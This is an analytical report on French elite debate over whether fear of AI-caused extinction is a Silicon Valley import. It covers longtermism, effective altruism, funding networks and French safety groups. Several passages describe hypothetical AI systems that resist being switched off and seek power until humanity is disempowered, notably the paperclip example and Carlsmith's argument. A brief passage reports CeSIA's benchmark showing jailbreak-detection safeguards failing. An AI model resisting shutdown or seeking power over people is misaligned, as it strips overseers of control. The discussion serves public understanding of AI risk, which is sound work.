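# Existential AI risk as a Silicon Valley idea in French elite debate

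## What French critics mean by calling extinction risk a Silicon Valley idea

Since 2023 many French politicians, officials, entrepreneurs and writers have treated the fear that artificial intelligence (AI) could wipe out humanity as an American idea. Benoit (2026) takes this view in *IA : à qui profite la peur de la fin du monde ?*, an article for the left-wing news site Blast. He writes that everyone in Silicon Valley is announcing the end of the world, from engineers who quit in protest to billionaires who quote the Apocalypse. He argues that a deliberately vague danger brings in investors' money and lets the AI giants write the rules, while the public forgets about the energy they consume and the jobs they threaten.

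The general criticism, which this report calls the import claim, is that concern about extinction from AI is an American tech-industry idea and that people should discount it for that reason. French critics often fail to separate the claim about where the idea comes from and the claim about what follows from its origin.

### What the fear is

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. An asteroid strike could be one, and so could a permanent worldwide tyranny. Arguments that AI poses such a risk usually involve two other ideas, artificial general intelligence (AGI) and loss of control. AGI is AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks. Loss of control means that AI systems act outside what their makers or users intend, and nobody can readily stop or correct them.

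The worry is roughly that engineers will give a system a goal that isn't quite what they meant, and that the system will plan better than they do. It can't reach its goal if someone switches it off, so a good enough planner has a reason to prevent that, even without malice. The usual example is a machine that turns the planet into paperclip factories, one of the five scenarios in *L'IA pourrait-elle vraiment provoquer la disparition de l'humanité ?* (2026), a guide on the French technology site Numerama.

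French critics mostly target the idea of a runaway machine, but some of the other scenarios don't involve one. AI could help someone make a biological weapon or contribute to starting a nuclear war. A reader who finds the runaway machine silly still has reason to consider the biological weapon. Numerama suggests that the most credible danger may be slower damage to societies through unemployment, disinformation and division.

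The term AGI is also a problem because its meaning shifts. In *Les risques de l'IA*, a study for the Paris foreign-policy institute Ifri, Pajot (2024) defines it as the stage at which AI could carry out the same cognitive tasks as a human brain, and elsewhere he writes of a "supposed" general AI. He notes that Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker Nvidia, adopted a less demanding definition of AGI before saying it could arrive within five years.

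### How it reached French politics

Two public appeals in the spring of 2023 brought the subject to France. In March the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop developing more powerful AI for six months. The letter included the question "Should we risk loss of control of our civilization?" *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign* (Kahn, 2023), a report in *Fortune*, led with the two American celebrities, but the list was more mixed. Mila (2023), the AI institute in Montreal, named the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell ahead of Musk in a French-language release, and also named Rachel Bronson, president of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*.

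The second appeal, in May, was a single sentence: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside other large risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. According to MacCarthy (2025), in *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance*, hundreds of prominent people signed it. They included the heads of the leading American laboratories, which did a lot to make the French associate the idea with Silicon Valley.

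In parliament, Jean-Philippe Ardouin, a deputy from President Macron's party, quoted the pause letter's line about systems that not even their creators can understand, predict or reliably control, and said he agreed. His question began with a worry about civilisation but ended by asking what the government would do to protect internet users, especially the youngest. Emmanuelle Ménard, a deputy outside any parliamentary group, also put a written question on the dangers of AI, *Les dangers de l'intelligence artificielle* (2023), which the government took eleven months to answer.

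Ministers could also discuss AI in terms of digital sovereignty, meaning a state's ability to run and govern its digital technology without depending on foreign firms or governments. This was the theme of the evening when Jean-Noël Barrot, then the minister for digital affairs, spoke at a business club on 17 April 2023, less than three weeks after *Fortune* reported the pause letter. Wavestone's *Quelle politique nationale en matière de souveraineté numérique ?* (2023), the published account of the meeting, introduces ChatGPT as a matter of France's and Europe's place in the technology race.

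The fullest official answer came in March 2024 from the Artificial Intelligence Commission, a group of experts appointed by the French government and chaired by Anne Bouverot and the economist Philippe Aghion. The commission's *Our AI* (2024) sets aside the "horror scenarios put forward by some" and says that today's AI systems will not end humanity. A heading in the full report asks whether we should be afraid of AI, and the answer begins with "No".

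That reply only partly answers the warning, because the signatories of May 2023 were worried about future systems, while the commission's confident sentence is about the ones then in use. The commission was more careful about later systems. It called an existential threat hypothetical and said it might never materialise and should not dominate policy, but it also asked for vigilance and for a French capacity to evaluate the most advanced models. Its passage describes the extinction statement, with 60 signatories, but the footnote mistakenly cites the pause letter. *Counter-Expertise to the AI Commission Report*, a rebuttal, objected that the commission had disregarded the opinions of a significant portion of AI experts without giving any justification.

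The public was more worried about AI than the French Artificial Intelligence Commission was. An Ipsos survey from May and June 2023, which the commission cites, found that 68% of French respondents favoured pausing AI development, compared with 74% in the United States and 79% in China.

In November 2023, France and 27 other countries signed a declaration on the risks of frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, at the British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Pouget (2024), in *France’s AI Summit Is a Chance to Reshape Global Narratives on AI*, observes that France signed such texts while playing down the dangers they described. France also nearly derailed the AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on AI, while trying to weaken its new restrictions on powerful systems.

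When Macron hosted the third such summit in Paris in February 2025, the final statement gave priority to innovation. Max Tegmark, who heads the Future of Life Institute, complained that the summit had killed the process begun at Bletchley, and MacCarthy, an American academic, was delighted that it had. JD Vance, the American vice-president, was the loudest critic in Paris of "handwringing about safety". This makes it hard to treat fear of extinction as America's position, since by then Washington and the French critics were saying much the same thing about it, even though the United States refused to sign the French text.

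The subject came back in September 2026, when Saillofest (2026) wrote in *L'appel d'un ingénieur pour ralentir le développement de l'IA*, published in the Paris review *Le Grand Continent*, that a leading engineer at the American AI company Anthropic put the chance of AI annihilating humanity in the coming years above 10%. In October, *Y a-t-il un pilote dans l'IA?* (Stubbs, 2026), published in the conservative magazine *Causeur*, described frightened Silicon Valley insiders who were resigning and American reluctance to regulate, since slowing innovation would mean leaving first place to the Chinese. Meanwhile, French officials had begun to treat American models as a security threat in their own right.

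### Who makes the claim

"Elite" here means people who have a public platform or influence policy. They include ministers, presidential envoys (Bouverot later organised the Paris summit), members of parliament, founders, investors, scientists, essayists and journalists. Arthur Mensch, who runs the French AI company Mistral, is included because he accused American rivals of marketing fear.

These critics have very different politics. The commission wanted €5 billion of public investment a year for five years so that France could catch up, while Blast files its article under "capitalism" and "technofascism". *Pourquoi l'IA ne va pas tous nous tuer d'ici 10 ans* (2026), published in NVO, the magazine of the CGT trade union, calls the extinction thesis a belief that research has repeatedly refuted and that helps the tech giants steer public debate and regulation. "Refuted" is too strong, because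 the thesis is a forecast about machines that don't exist yet, and researchers of Russell's standing take it seriously. *La véritable I.A.pocalypse ?* (Fourquet and Cattan, 2026) argues that the true dangers are the ones facing democracies.

The French computer scientist Yann LeCun won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. *Yann LeCun, ex-directeur scientifique de l'IA chez Meta, dit n'avoir aucune crainte*, an article on the French developers' site Developpez.com, reports that he has no fear of human extinction and thinks Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is deluding himself. But LeCun made his name in industry as chief AI scientist at Meta, a Silicon Valley company. Pajot writes that the enthusiasts and the alarmists both come from Silicon Valley. If that origin is enough to discount a view of AI's future, it discounts the optimism as well as the fear of extinction.

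Not everyone in the French elite debate called extinction risk a Silicon Valley idea. *Pour une autorité française de l'IA*, a paper from Institut Montaigne, a think tank close to business, argued for model evaluation as a minimum safety net that would let public authorities step in when a risk became unacceptable. Many people outside France also make the claim. For example, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, published in the British magazine *Prospect*, Ball presents the destruction of humanity as a story that the AI industry itself has imposed.

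It is hard to say how common the view is among French decision-makers, because the evidence is mostly quotations, books and hearings. No systematic count of French speeches or press coverage was found. Pajot's study comes closest to a survey of the rhetoric, but it is qualitative. People who express their views sharply are also more likely to be quoted, so opinion may be less settled than it looks.

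Dismissive remarks about fear of AI in parliamentary hearings are also hard to interpret, because they often concern some other fear. In March 2024, according to the Assemblée nationale's record, the parliamentarian who opened a hearing with the commission's chairs wanted to spare the public "fantasmes" about AI, and gave unemployment as the first example. That November, according to the Assemblée's minutes, members presenting a parliamentary report on AI borrowed Marie Curie's line that nothing is to be feared and everything is to be understood. Both remarks are hard to read as judgments on extinction risk.

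### Four charges

The import claim bundles four accusations:

1. Fear of extinction is a foreign philosophy, which grew out of effective altruism (a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find where money and effort do the most good) and longtermism (the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority of our time).
2. It is a faith or a fiction, with a machine god and a last judgement taken from religion and the cinema.
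3. It is marketing that distracts, since a firm that calls its product dangerous is also calling it powerful, and people who are watching for the apocalypse pay less attention to present harms.
4. It is a way to shut out competitors, because frightened governments write rules that only the largest firms can afford to follow.

All four charges appear within a few pages of Pajot's study. He describes effective altruism as a current from Silicon Valley, finds the alarmists apocalyptic and messianic, says their talk conveniently draws attention away from regulation and tax, and suspects that some of them want higher barriers to entry. An early example of the philosophical charge is *The fight over a ‘dangerous’ ideology shaping AI debate* (The Star, August 2023), a news story datelined Paris that introduced longtermism as "Silicon Valley's favourite philosophy".

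The charges are less compatible than critics make them seem. Calling someone a believer implies that he is sincere, which conflicts with calling him a salesman who spreads a fear he doesn't share. A movement can contain both kinds of people, and one person might be a bit of each, but a critic who calls the same executive a zealot and a cynic should explain how he can be both. Pajot at least sees the difficulty. He says that the sincerity of these positions is open to question, and points to Musk and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who warn about AGI while racing to build it.

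### Where an idea comes from and whether it is true

Suppose a roofer tells a homeowner that the chimney is about to fall. He would earn money from the repair, so the owner has good reason not to take his word for it, but his motive is no evidence that the chimney is sound. The owner can go up and look, or pay a surveyor who gains nothing either way. If the surveyor finds a crack, the roofer's motives no longer matter.

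A speaker's origin or interests can be a reason to give their testimony less weight, but they don't refute independent evidence. The Anthropic engineer's 10% is testimony. A reader who can't see the reasoning behind it has to rely on the engineer's judgement and honesty, and may fairly discount it. An experiment that outsiders can repeat relies less on trust. Tests that a company runs on its own model and publishes are harder to classify, because their independence depends on how much access outsiders get.

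A founder who sells AI models in Paris also gains or loses depending on what governments believe about the danger, so his reassurance deserves as much skepticism as his rival's alarm. On some matters, such as a company's own plans, the interested party is even the best witness. *Artificial Intelligence, Existential Risk, and Why We Should Pay Attention*, a preprint defending the Silicon Valley warnings, starts from the fact that several large companies have publicly said they intend to build superintelligence.

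An idea's origin does little to settle whether it is right. An expert told the foreign affairs committee of the Assemblée nationale that the mathematician John McCarthy devised the term "artificial intelligence" in the 1950s as a marketing formula, to raise money for a new field. Even if that's true, the field exists, and the deputies were meeting to discuss its power. A person can also accept the account of an idea's origin without dismissing the risk it describes. AlgorithmWatch, a campaign group that scrutinises automated systems, thinks longtermism and effective altruism owe their outsized resources partly to their fit with Silicon Valley's ambitions, but it still says it takes long-term risks seriously.

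Each of the four charges, if true, would prove something different. If large firms want rules to keep rivals out, that is a reason to distrust the rules they propose, but the danger could still be real. A marketing motive would count against what companies say about their own products, but hardly at all against what an academic with nothing to sell says. The charge of faith or fiction goes deeper because it amounts to saying that there is no evidence to weigh, and only looking at the evidence can settle that. The foreign philosophy may give its followers a reason to care about people a million years from now that a French voter doesn't share, but that voter would presumably still want to avoid being killed.

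## Extinction risk as an American philosophy: effective altruism and longtermism

Effective altruism began as advice about giving to charity. Its founders, the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill, wanted donors to calculate where each pound would do the most good and give it there. In *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, a hostile essay in *Radical Philosophy*, Crary writes that the movement first concentrated on poverty in the global South and on factory farming, and that its affiliated groups came to direct more than $400 million a year.

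Longtermism came later, from some of the same people. Crary describes it as combining a historical claim with an ethical one. The historical claim is that humanity can now either destroy itself or secure a very long and good future, which makes our time unusually important. The ethical claim is that every extra person who lives a good life makes the world better, so human extinction would be an enormous loss because it would prevent so many good lives. Many philosophers reject the ethical claim. They think we should make people's lives go well, but that the number of people doesn't matter in itself.

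Effective altruists don't have to be longtermists. Peter Singer, the Australian philosopher whose work inspired the movement, doubts that we live at a special moment in history. He thinks getting people out of poverty and into school is about as likely as anything else to improve the future. A critic who uses the two names interchangeably therefore fails to distinguish people who buy mosquito nets from people who plan for the next million years.

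### How a tiny cut in risk can outweigh a million lives

Longtermists usually argue from expected value. To find the expected value of a choice, you multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. By this method, a one-in-ten chance of saving 50 people is worth five lives.

Suppose a foundation can pay either for mosquito nets, which would certainly save a million people, or for research that would lower the chance of human extinction by one in a million. (These numbers are invented.) If only the eight billion people alive today count, the research is worth

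8,000,000,000 × 0.000001 = 8,000 lives,

and the nets are 125 times better.

Now suppose that people who don't exist yet also count, and that humanity would otherwise go on to have ten trillion more of them. That isn't a wild figure, since today's rate of about 130 million births a year would produce it in roughly 77,000 years. The research is now worth a further

10,000,000,000,000 × 0.000001 = 10,000,000 lives,

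and it beats the nets ten to one. The research itself is exactly the same as before, and the foundation has only changed its mind about who counts.

This calculation has at least two problems. First, nobody can measure a one-in-a-million change in the chance of extinction. The research might achieve nothing or even speed up the dangerous technology, and because the estimate is multiplied by so many people, a small error in it can reverse the result. Second, if the research is worth ten million lives, the calculation seems to justify killing nine million people to get it done. Crary says that even the longtermists who oppose such measures offer very few safeguards against this reasoning.

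In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan replies that effective altruists treat these results as paradoxes and look for ways out. They talk about "getting off the crazy train", which means refusing to follow an argument beyond a certain point. Brennan admits that they struggle to find a principled place to stop.

### The charge, and who makes it in France

French critics rarely set out the philosophical charge step by step, but it comes to something like this:

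1. Worry about extinction from AI rests on longtermism.
2. Longtermism is the creed of American tech billionaires.
3. So the worry can be set aside.

The conclusion doesn't follow even if both premises are true, since billionaires are sometimes right. A stronger argument would replace the second premise with the claim that longtermism is false, which Crary tries to show. The worry would then lose its support no matter who believed in it, but this argument also needs the first premise.

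A story that Agence France-Presse (AFP), the French news agency, sent out from Paris in August 2023 makes most of the case against longtermism. In the version published by the Turkish newspaper *Hürriyet Daily News*, AFP reported that longtermism had helped to frame the AI debate around human extinction. It explained that longtermists envisage trillions of future people who together matter far more than anyone alive now. It quoted Émile Torres, a former longtermist who now campaigns against the movement, on the danger of combining a near-infinite utopia with a morality in which the ends can justify the means. AFP also reported that when someone on Twitter asked Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI risk, how many people could die to prevent a hostile superintelligence, he answered that there only needed to be enough survivors "to form a viable reproductive population."

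AFP described the arithmetic fairly, and Yudkowsky's answer shows that Crary's worry about it has some basis. The story is weaker on the billionaires. It names the investors Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen as backers of projects linked to the movement, but Andreessen's funding is weak evidence that fear of AI is a billionaires' belief, because he is one of the loudest opponents of slowing AI down. In Brennan's summary, Andreessen thinks people who push for delay have the blood of sick children on their hands, because AI could have saved those children.

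In April 2024 the computer scientist and philosopher Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, a former chair of the ethics committee at France's national research centre, the CNRS, gave a lecture on the same subject in Paris. The lecture notice, ICP's *Longtermisme, altruisme efficace et transhumanisme* (2024), calls effective altruism and longtermism an ideology of tech billionaires who also defend transhumanism, the project of using technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind. It begins with the downfall of Sam Bankman-Fried, a prominent effective altruist who committed an enormous fraud at FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange he founded. The fraud is a good reason to be careful about the movement's donors, but it has no bearing on what a powerful AI system would do.

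*Apocalypse Nerds* (2025), by the journalists Nastasia Hadjadji and Olivier Tesquet, is about the ideas of tech billionaires. In *L’avenir du technofascisme* (2026), an interview about the book, they describe an alliance between reactionaries and technology bosses who share enemies, including democratic institutions and international law, more than principles. They explain that Thiel uses the word "apocalypse" in its Greek sense of a revelation, and that when these men predict the end of civilisation they are often thinking of their own end. The apocalypse in the book's title isn't mainly about AI killing everyone.

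Hadjadji and Tesquet mostly discuss libertarians and counter-revolutionaries, many of them European, rather than Oxford moral philosophers. They trace the movement back to Joseph de Maistre and other enemies of the French Revolution, whose ideas went to America, changed there and came back as a "produit d'importation idéologique", an ideological import. They add that the ideology hides ordinary business interests, such as the government contracts of Palantir, the surveillance company Thiel invested in. Thibault Prévost's book *Les prophètes de l'IA* (2024) also focuses more on what apocalyptic talk sells.

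*Apocalypse Nerds* gives some support to the idea that powerful Americans hold strange beliefs about the end of the world, but very little to the claim that fear of AI depends on longtermism. Jean-Louis Missika, one of the interviewers, also objected that Thiel and Andreessen are a minority in Silicon Valley, and that most other bosses there backed Donald Trump out of pragmatism.

### The TESCREAL label

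Torres and the AI ethicist Timnit Gebru widened the target from longtermism to a whole family of beliefs, which they call TESCREAL. The online biography *Émile P. Torres* dates their paper *The TESCREAL bundle* to April 2024, and its subtitle mentions both eugenics and the promise of utopia through AGI. The last three letters stand for effective altruism (EA) and longtermism. Brennan explains the others roughly as follows:

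- Transhumanism is the belief that people should use technology to enhance themselves, for example by living indefinitely.
- Extropianism is the belief that we should settle space and become, or create, many new kinds of minds.
- Singularitarianism is the belief that people will build a superhuman intelligence fairly soon.
- Cosmism is nearly the same thing as extropianism.
- Rationalism is a community, founded by Yudkowsky, that tries to help people reach true beliefs and make better decisions.

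Brennan thinks the label has some use. Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research and Andreessen wants to speed it up, but they agree that human minds aren't unique, that the future will soon get very strange, and that intelligence descended from ours should spread to other stars. An outsider who doesn't know this will find their quarrel hard to follow. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, whom a medieval peasant would find very similar because they all believe in voting.

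Brennan argues that Torres treats the assumptions behind a conversation as beliefs that everyone in it holds, when plenty of effective altruists worry about AI without wanting to live forever or colonise space. Brennan also argues that Torres is really objecting to academic moral philosophy, which is full of repugnant thought experiments, and that Torres has found little evidence that anyone acts on them. On Bankman-Fried, Brennan responds that every large movement contains some people who do evil things, and that effective altruists universally condemned his fraud.

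Brennan's essay appeared in *Asterisk*, a magazine close to effective altruism, so its account is likely to be sympathetic. Its answer about Bankman-Fried is also somewhat incomplete, because condemning a fraud afterwards doesn't show that the movement's reasoning played no part in it. But the complaint about bundling seriously weakens the French charge, because belonging to TESCREAL can't explain why anybody fears extinction if both the person who most wants to stop AI and the person who most wants to build it belong to it.

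### Whether the worry needs longtermism

If the foundation's research lowered the chance of extinction by one percentage point, it would save 80 million lives in expectation, counting only people alive today. That is eighty times as many as the nets would save. The two options break even when the research lowers the chance by one in 8,000, because a million people are one 8,000th of the eight billion now alive. With any larger reduction, the research saves more lives than the nets even if the foundation ignores future generations.

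People need longtermism to justify the worry only if the danger is very unlikely or nobody can do much about it. Someone who agrees with the Anthropic engineer that AI has more than a 10% chance of annihilating humanity in the coming years can worry simply because they don't want to die. Brennan says that people who worry about AI generally expect very powerful systems well before 2100, and that hardly anyone has reorganised their life around a one-in-a-billion chance. Brennan thinks the real disagreement with Torres is about the facts, and that "The philosophy doesn't really enter into it."

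That last remark goes too far, because longtermism can change how people rank disasters. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that global warming has a 10% chance of killing half of humanity, after which the survivors recover, and that AI has a 2% chance of killing everyone. Counting only the living, the expected loss is 400 million lives from warming and 160 million from AI, so warming should come first. If we add the ten trillion future people, who would go unborn only in the AI disaster, the expected loss from AI becomes about 500 times the loss from warming.

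Crary's strongest complaint is that Ord and MacAskill ask whether climate change will cause extinction or "only" kill billions, and then treat rogue AI and engineered diseases as more critical. Brennan replies that longtermism might make climate change more important, since Ord gives it a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing human extinction. But that reply doesn't address the concern of a French politician who wants to put climate policy first because people are already suffering. That politician still disagrees with longtermists about whether AI should come first, though not about whether AI is dangerous.

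Another way to test the first premise is to look at the argument for the danger and see where the philosophy comes in. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, goes through a leading version by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who first wrote it while working for Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker close to effective altruism. Carlsmith's claims are that by 2070:

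1. It will be possible and affordable to build powerful AI systems that pursue goals.
2. People will have strong incentives to build them.
3. It will be much harder to build systems with the right goals than systems with the wrong goals that still look attractive to use.
4. Some of the systems with the wrong goals will seek power over people.
5. This will grow until humanity has lost all its power.
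6. That would be an existential catastrophe.

The sixth claim is a value judgement, and the rest are predictions about engineering, business and how machines behave. Thorstad notes that someone could reject the sixth, for example by denying that the world gets better when we improve the lives of people who would otherwise never exist. But someone who does can still object strongly to what happens to people already alive.

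Thorstad doubts the danger, and he objects mainly to the third and fourth claims. He accepts that power would help a machine achieve many goals. Money would help him achieve many of his, he says, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Supporting Carlsmith's conclusion requires showing that AI systems would pursue power even if it meant the total defeat of humanity. Thorstad thinks neither the informal arguments nor the mathematical theorems show this.

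He also asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, then asked whether it would consider giving every living person tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is weak evidence about more powerful systems, since a system can describe the right action without taking it. But Thorstad is at least arguing about what the machines would do, which anyone who wants to dismiss the danger has to do at some point.

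Some people have also come to this worry from politics that Silicon Valley would strongly reject. In *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, Pueyo (2018) writes from Barcelona as a supporter of degrowth, the view that rich economies shouldn't try to grow forever. He complains that people usually discuss superintelligence as a technical problem and never question the economic system producing it. He then imagines that engineers have solved the technical problem, so that AI systems do what the market demands, in a world where governments barely restrain firms.

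Pueyo assumes that competition favours firms that keep more of their earnings. In simplified form, what firms keep is

earnings kept = output − wages − payments to owners − wear and tear − taxes.

Competition pushes down every item after the first minus sign. Wages fall to what workers need to survive, or to nothing if machines are cheaper. Payments to owners fall too, because a firm that pays its shareholders loses ground to one that doesn't, and automated trading has made shareholders less and less useful. This can end in disaster even if no machine is badly programmed, and Pueyo sees little reason to think the rich would escape it.

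Pueyo's scenario is only a thought experiment, and it assumes away most of the laws and politics that might stop the process. He also relies heavily on Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher who did the most to popularise the subject, so his view isn't completely independent. But he shows that one can take the danger seriously while rejecting almost everything that French critics dislike about Silicon Valley.

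### Where the idea came from

The worry about losing control of machines is much older than longtermism, and it predates the name "Silicon Valley". In 1960 the American mathematician Norbert Wiener, who taught in Massachusetts, warned that if we use a machine whose operation we can't interrupt, we had better be sure that its purpose is the one we really want. Five years later the British statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on German codes at Bletchley Park, predicted an "ultraintelligent machine" that could design even better machines. He thought it would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control.

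The French critics have a point about the modern version, which is more American. Pueyo traces the current view of superintelligence, as either friendly or hostile depending on its goals, to a 2001 text by Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky taught himself the subject outside universities and started an institute to work on it, and Thiel was one of the early donors.

But Oxford made the idea respectable. Bostrom, who is Swedish, introduced the term "existential risk", founded the university's Future of Humanity Institute and in 2014 published *Superintelligence*, the best-known book on the subject. Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype, co-founded a Cambridge research centre on existential risk and the American Future of Life Institute, which later published the pause letter.

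Wiener, Yudkowsky and the rationalists are American. Good is British, Bostrom and Tallinn are neither American nor British, and effective altruism and longtermism come from a British university. AFP called longtermism Silicon Valley's favourite philosophy, which is compatible with these origins, but it is a mistake to infer from its popularity there that it was invented there.

### Who pays for it

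The critics' claims about funding are better supported. Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* lists more than 310 grants totaling more than $450 million. Most of Open Philanthropy's money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband, Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz.

Open Philanthropy has since changed its name to Coefficient Giving. Its *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) acknowledges that Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures account for a large share of all philanthropy for AI safety. It also estimates that donors gave about 20 times as much to fight climate change in 2023, some $9 billion to $15 billion, as they gave to AI safety in 2024. That implies AI safety received between $450 million and $750 million that year.

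American technology money also helped fund the organisations that published the two appeals that brought the subject to France in 2023. The Center for AI Safety, which published the one-sentence statement on extinction that May, had received support from Open Philanthropy the month before. Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety Exit Grant* (2023) records a further $1,866,559 that autumn. The Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, is less dependent on one source. According to its *Finances*, Elon Musk paid for its first programme of academic grants soon after the institute started in 2014, and the programmer Vitalik Buterin, a Russian-born Canadian, made a large donation in 2021.

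Crary also points to funding from FTX. Before the company went bankrupt in November 2022, its charitable fund had committed $14 million to MacAskill's main organisation, the Centre for Effective Altruism, and $15 million to Longview Philanthropy, which he advised.

Tallinn, a rich Estonian from the technology industry, is the main exception to the American pattern. Longterm Wiki's *Grant to AI Futures Project* names him as the source of about $2 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave in 2025 to the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

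This is good evidence that American fortunes have helped the idea spread, and it's fair to ask whether poorer causes would have got as much attention with the same money. It doesn't show that American tech billionaires as a group believe in longtermism, because Musk and Moskovitz have paid for work on the danger while Andreessen argues against the idea. A grant to the organisers of an open letter also doesn't explain why a computer scientist in Montreal or Berkeley signed it.

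### French speakers who share the worry

If the worry were just an American export, we would expect the French people who share it to have American backers and to talk like longtermists. The best-documented case is the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA), which French activists set up in Paris in spring 2024. It partly fits that description.

Several of the funders CeSIA lists belong to the world of effective altruism, including Longview Philanthropy, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which gives away Tallinn's money. CeSIA also received money from Effektiv Spenden, a German donation platform, and a Swedish foundation. Erasmus+, the European Union's education programme, paid for some of the training camps created by CeSIA's founders. One of CeSIA's advisers works at Anthropic.

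CeSIA's most direct link to effective altruism is its head of operations, Florent Berthet. He co-founded and ran EA France, according to a fundraising page on Manifund, a site where donors pay for charitable projects. The page also shows that CeSIA was small, with a first-year budget of $338,000, of which it had already raised $150,000.

CeSIA's public arguments are mostly about present systems and politics. Its researchers built a test for safeguards meant to detect "jailbreaks", attempts to use prompts to bypass an AI model's restrictions. Every safeguard they tried did badly on at least one set of examples, with detection rates below 34.2%. CeSIA's staff say they generally prefer to show failures that have already happened and avoid theoretical claims such as the orthogonality thesis, the idea that a very intelligent system could have almost any goal.

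A suspicious reader could take this as a sales technique, especially since CeSIA's staff write like effective altruists about "new narratives" for presenting the risks and about maximising their "counterfactual impact". But the test results don't depend on the motive, and other researchers can check them. CeSIA's staff also teach accredited courses at the École normale supérieure and have held round tables with France's data protection authority, its cybersecurity agency and Mistral, so French institutions evidently don't treat them as foreigners.

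A critic could use links like these to make the argument in Crary's essay, that effective altruism attracts large donations because it leaves alone the economic system that made its donors rich. If that were true of CeSIA, we would expect it to ask only for things that rich donors and technology companies would accept.

The evidence on this is mixed. After the AI summit in New Delhi in early 2026, CeSIA's *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA* mocked the final declaration of voluntary commitments. It asked for binding "red lines" and an international inspection agency like the one for nuclear energy. Most governments want much weaker rules, and the Trump administration rejected any global governance of AI. But the same newsletter cheerfully reports that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had just called for some form of international oversight too. That won't reassure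 critics who think large companies want rules for their own benefit.

At other times CeSIA has been less convenient for the companies. A few weeks later, its newsletter *L'enfer est pavé de bonnes inventions* (2026) reported that CeSIA had organised a workshop in London for company employees and safety researchers, partly because Anthropic had dropped a promise not to train or release models without sufficient safeguards. Most of the newsletter is about autonomous weapons. It quotes Dominique de Villepin, a former French prime minister, who said that we are on the threshold of something that is escaping us. He was talking about people losing control of the course of wars, a fear that does not depend on Oxford philosophy.

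Coefficient Giving is the largest American donor in the field. Its staff write that a group working on European policy benefits from having "identifiably European funders", and they encourage other donors to step in for that reason. French critics could call this an attempt to hide American influence. The staff are also admitting that people in Europe are reasonable to care where the money comes from.

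Pause IA, the French branch of an international movement that started in the Netherlands, wants a halt to the development of the most powerful AI systems. Its founder, Maxime Fournes, blames American firms as readily as French critics do. In a post asking governments to negotiate a pause, he writes that "unaccountable US tech giants" must not be allowed to put everyone at risk. He sees the danger as American, rather than the fear of it. The contre-expertise, a rebuttal of the French AI commission's report, also doesn't rely on longtermism in its criticism that the commission ignored a significant portion of AI experts. There is much less evidence about the funding of Pause IA and the contre-expertise, and about their links to effective altruism, than there is for CeSIA.

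The French public isn't obviously on the critics' side. CeSIA's *Seuls 8 % des Français veulent accélérer l’IA* reports an OpinionWay poll in which 8% of French respondents wanted to speed up AI development in France and Europe, while 42% wanted to slow it down a lot or pause it for a while. Very few of those 42% can have formed this view by reading MacAskill. But CeSIA commissioned the poll, and people may want a pause because they're worried about their jobs, so the poll is weak evidence of how many fear extinction.

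Yoshua Bengio is the hardest person to reconcile with the view that worry about existential AI risk is a Californian philosophy. He was born in Paris, works in Montreal and shared the Turing Award with Yann LeCun, so he knows the technology as well as LeCun does. In November 2023 he became chair of the international scientific report on the safety of advanced AI, under a mandate from governments (Bengio, 2024). In June 2025 he started LoiZéro, a non-profit research organisation meant to put safety first (Bengio, 2025).

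Bengio has a link to the same money, since Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $2 million over two years for safety research at Mila, the Montreal institute he founded. A critic can reasonably mention the grant, though Bengio was already one of the most famous computer scientists in the world and had other ways to fund research. In interviews, he has explained his change of mind by saying he wondered whether his grandson would still have a life in 20 years.

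## Extinction risk as religion or science fiction

Critics who call fear of AI a religion need different evidence from critics who call it science fiction, though the two can sound alike. The first group claims that believers hold their views as a faith, with prophets and a day of judgement. The second claims that nobody has observed anything to suggest that AI could escape human control. Proving one claim wouldn't prove the other, because believers are sometimes right and sober engineers are sometimes wrong.

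### Arthur Mensch and the machine god

Arthur Mensch, the head of Mistral, dismissed talk of AGI as religious in April 2024. "The whole AGI rhetoric is about creating God," he told the *New York Times*, and added, "I'm a strong atheist. So I don't believe in AGI." Hogg (2024) reported the remarks for *Fortune* in *Millennial boss of French OpenAI challenger says tech CEOs' obsession with AI*.

Taken literally, this is a bad argument. The God that atheists reject is supposed to exist already and to have made the world, whereas AGI would be a product that people make. It would only have to match them at most intellectual tasks, which is far short of omnipotence. Atheism is therefore no reason to doubt that people can build it.

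Atheism may even make AGI more plausible. Someone who thinks human intelligence comes from an immaterial soul has a reason to doubt that a machine could match it, a reason that a materialist lacks. A decade before Mensch's interview, the Paris philosopher François Kammerer argued in *Singularité technologique, Singularité théologique* (2013) that an atheist who believes only in the material universe should take the arrival of a god-like being seriously.

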